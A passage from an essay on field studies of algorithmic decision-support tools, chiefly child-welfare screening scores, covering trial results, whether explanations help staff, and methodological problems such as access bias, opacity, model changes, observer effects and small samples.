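| Grimon and Mills | Families randomly assigned to have a score or not | Hospital visits linked to harm | Less harm, with the same number of investigations |
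| Douglas County trial | Teams randomly assigned each day to see scores or not | Discussion time and investigations | Small changes; too few cases to judge children's safety |
| Baron and colleagues | Referrals with and without a score for the supervisor, at random | Placements, services and later reports | More intervention at the highest risk, fewer later reports |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Morning and afternoon meetings | Investigations and their type | Small effects that faded |
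| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Black and white children before and after the launch | Racial gaps in investigations and removals | Smaller gaps, mostly among high-risk referrals |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. If Grimon and Mills had measured only investigation rates, their study would have looked like another trial in which a score made no difference. The Douglas County tool could have had the same benefit for children without the trial detecting it.

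Sample size matters too. Grimon and Mills' main result was an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.025. A trial with that standard error has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect is at least about 0.07, or 2.8 standard errors. If the true effect is 0.05, the trial would reach significance only about half the time, so a null result from a smaller trial does not contradict theirs. But when trials have such a low chance of detecting an effect, those that do reach significance tend to overstate it, and the next county to adopt a score should probably expect injuries to fall by less than 21%.

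The tools were also used differently. Allegheny's software turned a high score into a default decision, while the Colorado trial's tool left the decision to a team that had already heard the allegation. We would expect a default to change decisions most in high-risk cases, which is where Rittenhouse and colleagues found the change. Without a default, staff are free to combine the score with what they know, but this helps only if they know something useful and have time to discuss it.

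### Testing the explanation

None of these child-welfare studies tested whether explaining a score helps. In the Colorado trial, neither group learned why a family had received its score, so the fall in injuries is not evidence that explanations help. The trial does show that a team can benefit from a score without an explanation.

An explanation might have improved on that result, but it might also have undone some of the benefit. If the score helped because it covered the family's history and let workers concentrate on the new allegation, a list of historical factors could have drawn their attention back to the history. Grimon and Mills think it helped that workers clearly understood what data went into the tool, and suggest that simplifying algorithms may be an alternative to making them more elaborate.

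A field experiment at a fashion retailer comes closer to testing the explanation. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports that employees deciding how much stock to send to each shop overrode an interpretable algorithm more often than an opaque one, and their decisions were worse. DeStefano and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because employees who could follow the algorithm's reasoning thought they knew how to correct it. Knowing that colleagues had helped to test the opaque algorithm reassured employees who used it, much as clinicians who used the TREWS sepsis alert relied on their colleagues' recommendations.

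This result is awkward for designers who hope that explanations will lead to better overrides. But the experiment tested an algorithm that people could follow, which is different from adding an explanation to one they can't. Employees were also reacting to two different algorithms, so the result may not carry over to a single model shown with and without its reasons. It also doesn't show that call screeners would do worse if they overrode more. A screener who has just spoken to both parents in a custody dispute knows something important that the model doesn't, while a retail employee's hunch about next week's sales may add much less information.

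A direct test would give every team the score and show the reasons for a random half of families. It would have to be very large if it used hospital visits as the outcome. If the reasons added a quarter as much benefit as the score itself, the test would need 16 times as many children to have the same chance of detecting the effect, or about 75,000 instead of 4,681.

Workers would also carry what they learned from one case to the next. A screener who reads on Monday that earlier reports raised one family's score will remember it on Tuesday, when another family's score appears without an explanation. Randomising whole offices would prevent this, but few agencies have enough offices for such a trial.

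A smaller trial could test whether reasons help staff reject wrong scores, which is closer to what designers intend. Researchers can make the AI wrong as often as they like in a laboratory, but they can't put false scores on real families' cases on a working hotline. They would have to wait for the tool to make mistakes and then identify the wrong scores. In roughly the first 16 months of the Allegheny tool, even a serious fault produced only 41 mistaken flags.

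## Problems of method in studying deployed systems

A field trial of explanations needs an agency that is willing to show some scores without explanations. Even a researcher who only wants to sit beside a call screener needs the agency's permission, and getting it is often the first difficulty.

### Getting in

Kawakami and colleagues write that public agencies rarely give researchers access, and credit Allegheny County for doing so. An agency that expects a good report has more reason to grant access than one whose tool is failing. Suppose a tool works well in ten agencies and badly in ten others, and that eight of the first group but only two of the second let researchers in. Even if every study were honest, eight of the ten would describe a success, although the tool works well in only half of the agencies.

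Nobody seems to have measured how large this bias is. Some of the most detailed studies describe tools that ran into problems, such as the sales predictions at the telecoms company. A company may agree to a study before it knows how the tool will turn out, and researchers may find failures more interesting to write about. It helps when researchers report who refused. In Pinggu, 12 of the 18 clinics didn't take part, so readers at least know that most of the district's clinics are missing.

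The anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork among people who build music recommendation systems and in 2017 published a set of tactics for researchers who can't get full access. As he explains in Social Science Space's *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018), they can interview people in many positions, take part in the work where possible, and otherwise go to conferences and hackathons, where people from secretive companies talk about what they do. He points out that ethnographers have long studied groups that keep secrets, including Freemasons and stage magicians.

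Seaver also asked engineers to explain basic techniques that he already understood. They compared their work to gardening, plumbing, architecture or policing, and he learned from these comparisons how they thought about it. A researcher could similarly ask a nurse to explain a risk score as she would to a new colleague. Her answer would reveal her mental model without the researcher asking whether she trusts the tool.

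These tactics are better suited to studying the people who build a tool than the people who use it. Researchers at a hackathon can learn how developers imagine nurses, but not whether nurses open the explanation panel during a night shift.

Someone who already works in the organisation can see more than an outsider. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025) is an autoethnography, a study of the researcher's own experience, that describes the hidden work of getting generative AI to function amid office politics. The paper acknowledges that its findings come from a single case and are not statistically generalisable. It also treats workarounds as useful innovation, though a manager at the same organisation might have described them differently.

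### Seeing the model

A researcher who gains access to an organisation may still not know how its tool works. Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, summarises three kinds of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. A company may keep its code and data secret. People who can see the code may lack the training to read it. A machine learning model may classify cases in a way that even a trained programmer can't follow. Christin adds the size of many systems as a fourth kind, citing Google's internet services, which relied on more than two billion lines of code.

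Opacity depends on the user as well as the system, a point that *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes from Burrell and applies to the military. For example, researchers who read Allegheny County's published documentation learned details that many call screeners didn't know. Developers may also overstate how hard a system is to explain, as the Dutch police data scientists seem to have done. A researcher who doesn't check such a claim may report a developer's choice as a technical limit.

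A confidentiality agreement can sometimes give a researcher access to a system that a company keeps secret, but the company may then want a say in what the researcher publishes. A researcher who can't read code can work with a colleague who can, though this costs money. Neither approach helps much when nobody can follow how the model works.

Audits compare a system's inputs with its outputs, so they can find discrimination without the vendor's help. The news organisation ProPublica used public records requests to obtain the files of more than 10,000 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and analysed the scores that a tool called COMPAS had given them. An audit like this can't show what a judge does with a score. Seaver also objects, in a passage that Christin quotes, that audits reinforce the idea of the algorithm as a black box by treating its inner workings as unknowable.

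Christin proposes three ways to study what happens around an algorithm instead:

- **Refraction** means watching what changes when a tool enters an organisation. Some newsrooms that received live figures on their readers dismissed them as "vanity metrics", while others welcomed them as democratic feedback.
- **Comparison** means studying tools in different settings. In her work with Sarah Brayne, police did not find their predictive software especially opaque, but legal professionals often found risk assessments mysterious.
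- **Triangulation** means using algorithms to gather data. For a study of YouTube channels that cover celebrity feuds, Christin and a colleague contacted creators whom the platforms' own algorithms had recommended.

The comparison of police and courts involves different tools as well as different organisations, so it is hard to tell which difference accounts for the contrast. With triangulation, the platform can influence who ends up in the sample. Triangulation is also of little use in a hospital, because a sepsis alert doesn't recommend people to interview. Refraction is the most useful of the three methods for studying explanations, because the researcher needs to see only the screen and the people using it.

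None of these methods can establish whether a worker was right to distrust a score. Kawakami and colleagues could identify mistaken beliefs about the Allegheny tool only because they could compare those beliefs with the county's documentation.

### When the model changes

Seaver describes large online systems as buggy and constantly changing, because people keep making decisions about them. Decision support tools likewise change. The Allegheny tool began to use the type of allegation in 2018, after workers had asked for it to count. Three of the nine screeners and three of the four supervisors in Kawakami and colleagues' study had used the tool since its launch. If one of them said that allegations made no difference to the score, this might have been true of the 2016 version. The worker would then need to hear about the update rather than get a general lesson on how the tool works. An interviewer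 could check whether the belief was outdated by asking when the worker had formed it.

The conditions around a deployed tool can also change. Eiermann and colleagues report that Douglas County updated its tool after the first deployment and moved its meetings online during the pandemic. The share of reports the county investigated fell by 8 to 10 percent between 2020 and 2025 as it tried to address over-reporting of families of colour. They warn that their findings may not apply to tools that are calibrated differently.

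Studies of tools built on commercial language models may be even harder to reproduce. *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted* (2025) argues that research done with these models is almost impossible to reproduce because vendors keep replacing them. That argument is about AI used to do research, but it should apply equally to a study of a clinic's AI adviser if the vendor later withdraws the model.

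Researchers can note the date and software version of every observation and keep screenshots. Christin and her colleague archived screenshots for their YouTube study, but hospital screenshots may contain patient records and need much stricter protection. Researchers can also ask the developer not to change the tool during the study. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it may leave patients exposed to a known fault. At Penda Health, freezing the software would have left it too slow to be useful.

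### Reading that leaves no trace

Reading is hard to observe. A click log doesn't record it, and an observer across the desk may not be able to tell which part of the screen a worker is looking at. Eye-tracking glasses can record where the worker looks. The pair that Nagendran and colleagues used had one camera facing outwards and two pointed at the physician's eyes. They think eye tracking in a real hospital would require less intrusive equipment and a way to protect the privacy of the staff and patients on video. The glasses also failed to detect some physicians' pupils reliably, which reduced an already small sample.

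Eye tracking can show where someone looked, but not what she made of it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* suggests examining whether users of medical imaging tools go back to the original evidence after they see the AI's output. Going back seems a better sign of checking than the time they spend on the explanation. On a ward, an observer might see this without eye-tracking glasses, for example when a nurse reads "breathing rate 32" and then opens the chart to find out who entered it.

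Response times can mislead when there is nothing to compare them with. In the online experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants took about four times as long over their final choice with a text explanation as with none, and about three times as long with a bar chart, after adjustment for other factors. Most of them must therefore have paid some attention to the explanations, although the median time of 5.9 seconds, taken alone, seems too short for much reading.

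The same comparison in a workplace would require a group of staff who didn't get explanations. Managers may not agree to this if they have already told everyone that the explanations make the tool safe.

### Questions that change behaviour

Researchers can ask workers what they are thinking, since they can't observe it directly. Kawakami and colleagues asked call screeners and supervisors to think aloud while making decisions, and asked them questions as they worked, though never while a screener was on a call. But a supervisor who has to talk about a score may look at it for longer than she would alone.

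Asking people to talk about their work can change how they do it, depending on what they are asked to say. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* summarises a meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that people's performance didn't change when they only said what they were thinking, but improved when they also had to explain it. There is some evidence that the effect of thinking aloud varies between tasks. A researcher who says "Keep talking while you work" is therefore less likely to affect users' decisions than one who asks "Why did you go against the score?", which also resembles a question from a supervisor.

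Thinking aloud has other weaknesses. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, notes that physicians can report only the thoughts they are aware of. A nurse who never mentions the explanation may therefore still have been influenced by it. The study also notes that a researcher listening on the phone may encourage answers that sound good.

Comments from other people can also affect decisions. In the simulations reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a colleague's intervention persuaded a minority of physicians to follow an unsafe AI recommendation. A visiting researcher who sounds impressed by the tool might have a similar but probably weaker effect.

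Asking staff about an explanation probably makes them more likely to read it. If they still don't look at it when a researcher keeps mentioning it, that is fairly strong evidence that they don't normally use it. If they do look, that is much weaker evidence of what they do on an ordinary shift. A cautious researcher can watch in silence for the first few days and ask about the display only at the end, though she won't understand some of what she sees.

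Filming meetings avoids the interviewer's influence, but filming alone doesn't let researchers ask follow-up questions. The Douglas County teams never mentioned the chart of removal rates beside the score. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the large number may have drawn all their attention, or that the rates in the middle of the scale may have differed too little to seem meaningful. Asking the teams about the chart after the meeting might have shown why they never mentioned it.

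Interviewers can ask about particular events rather than general habits. For *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), researchers at a software organisation asked staff about a specific recent task, which makes it harder to answer with a general claim such as "I always check the reasons". The paper still treats the answers as reports of behaviour rather than observations of it, because people can misremember recent events too.

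### Protecting workers who break rules

Some of the most useful findings come from workers admitting things their managers might punish, such as leaving a relative off a report to lower the score. In an office with four supervisors, attributing a quotation to "a supervisor" narrows the speaker down to four people. Kawakami and colleagues reported workers' length of service and other details only in aggregate, and left participant numbers off a few sensitive quotations.

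Quoting workers without identifying details protects them but hides information from readers. If three unnumbered quotations describe pressure to follow a system's score, readers can't tell whether they came from three people or one, or whether the speakers were new or experienced.

*Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) reports a study in a consulting firm with about 60 employees. The researchers collected no demographic information because it could easily have identified people, and they had promised to present their findings to the firm. They therefore couldn't examine whether the AI feedback on inclusion in meetings worked differently for men and women.

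Workers may also hide what they do from researchers. *Configuration Work* (2025) reports that many people use generative AI without their employer's approval, then conceal this or play it down when asked. The paper proposes a "studio" to which workers bring their conversation logs and memories. There they do exercises designed to disrupt their usual way of working and make the AI's role easier to see. But workers choose which logs to bring, and the exercises aren't ordinary work.

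Even perfect anonymity can't keep an agency from ending a practice that a study reveals. Once a researcher publishes that screeners leave relatives off reports, the agency can lock that part of the form. Workers may know this, which gives them another reason to stay quiet.

### Data that others can't check

After ProPublica released its COMPAS data, other researchers used it to propose different ways of measuring fairness. Few researchers who study child-welfare meetings could share their data this way. Eiermann and colleagues' agreement with Douglas County forbids them to share the transcripts and requires them to destroy the data when the agreement ends.

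The researchers published their analysis code and a description of how they coded the transcripts. They did the qualitative analysis twice, independently, and discussed the disagreements. Readers can follow these steps, but they can't check whether a remark such as "makes sense" sounded sincere or sarcastic in context, and the researchers won't be able to either once the transcripts are gone.

Reanalysis is worth some effort, since the claim that the Allegheny tool was more accurate than its users no longer held once the county supplied better files. An agency could let a second team examine confidential records on its premises, under the same rules as the first. This would take staff time, and the agency would again choose who sees the records.

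### What 21 cases can show

Observers often see only a few cases, which limits what they can conclude from never having seen something. Kawakami and colleagues watched 21 recommendations or decisions made with the Allegheny tool. Suppose that workers there run the tool a second time with a relative removed in 5% of cases, and that each case is independent of the others. The chance that a given case doesn't include this is 0.95, so the chance that none of the 21 does is:

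0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34

Even if the practice happened in one case in 20, the researchers would have about a one in three chance of missing it altogether. The table shows how that chance changes with the frequency of the practice and the number of cases.

| True frequency | Chance of seeing none in 21 cases | Chance of seeing none in 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 55% |
| 5% | 34% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 0.2% |
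| 20% | 1% | Less than 0.01% |

If observers never see a practice in 21 independent cases, they can rule out a frequency above about 13% with the usual 95% confidence. They can accurately report that they did not see it, and it may be reasonable to say that it is probably not common, but they cannot conclude that it does not happen. To have a 95% chance of seeing a practice at least once when it occurs in 5% of cases, they would need to observe 59 cases.

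The chance of missing the habit is higher than this, because the 21 cases were not independent. Two supervisors made 14 of the decisions, in a total of an hour and a half. The other seven were screeners' recommendations, so the cases came from nine people at most. If one worker in 20 has the habit every time and the others never do, the chance that none of nine workers has it is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. Watching the same two supervisors for another week would hardly reduce that chance.

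Rare mistakes by the tool are even easier to miss. While the database fault lasted, mistaken mandatory flags appeared on 41 of the 10,946 referrals in the reanalysis, or about 0.4%. At that rate, a researcher who watched 21 cases would have had a 92% chance of seeing none. She could have described in detail how staff worked with the tool without seeing them deal with a mistaken flag.

A single case can still disprove a claim that something never happens, as one did when the Allegheny screener denied that scores influenced her. Interviews also cover more events, because a worker can describe something that happened two years ago, but only if she noticed it and is willing to talk about it.

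### Findings from one site

Critics of workplace studies often say that findings from one site don't generalise, and they are right about frequencies. If a third of the screeners in one office leave relatives off reports, we shouldn't expect a third of screeners elsewhere to do the same. Eiermann and colleagues accept this limit on their study of one county.

Findings about how a practice works can apply more widely, provided that the researcher states the conditions they depend on. The Allegheny findings, for example, suggest that workers will adjust the data wherever changing an entry is easier for them than disagreeing openly. The false entries at the German bank fit this explanation. An office where staff can override a score freely but falsify entries anyway would count against it.

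A researcher who studies only one site can get the mechanism wrong. In Allegheny County, for example, they might attribute to the county's rules an effect that came from staff deciding in pairs rather than teams. A second site helps most if it differs from the first in one suspected cause and is otherwise similar, but such sites are rare. Studying two sites also usually means spending less time at each.

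Comparing teams inside one organisation takes fewer resources than comparing several organisations. For example, *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* covers eleven teams in the same company. Differences between the teams can't come from company-wide rules, but the study can't show what would happen under different rules.

The results of many field trials also might not hold elsewhere. Grimon and Mills ran their trial in one Colorado county, and injuries might not fall by the same amount in a county with different teams and caseloads.

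### Judging a claim that staff ignored an explanation

A reader who meets such a claim can ask four questions in order:

1. **Did the screen show an explanation, or offer one?** The Allegheny and Sepsis Watch screens didn't, so their users can't have ignored one.
2. **Did the worker open it?** This needs a log or an observer, unless the explanation appears by default. An unopened panel shows that she didn't use it in that case, but not why.
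3. **Did she read it?** She may mention one of the factors or go to check an entry. If there is no such sign, the answer is usually "unknown" rather than "no".
4. **Could it have changed her decision?** She must have seen it before she decided and been free to decide differently. It must also have contained something that bore on whether the output was right. The explanations in Nagendran and colleagues' simulation failed this test, because they were the same for safe and unsafe advice.

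A worker has ignored an explanation only if they could have used it to judge the output but paid it no attention. A nurse who reads it and keeps to her plan has considered it, and one who reads it out to a doctor has used it for something else. The interviews about TREWS don't answer the third question, so they don't show that clinicians ignored the stars.
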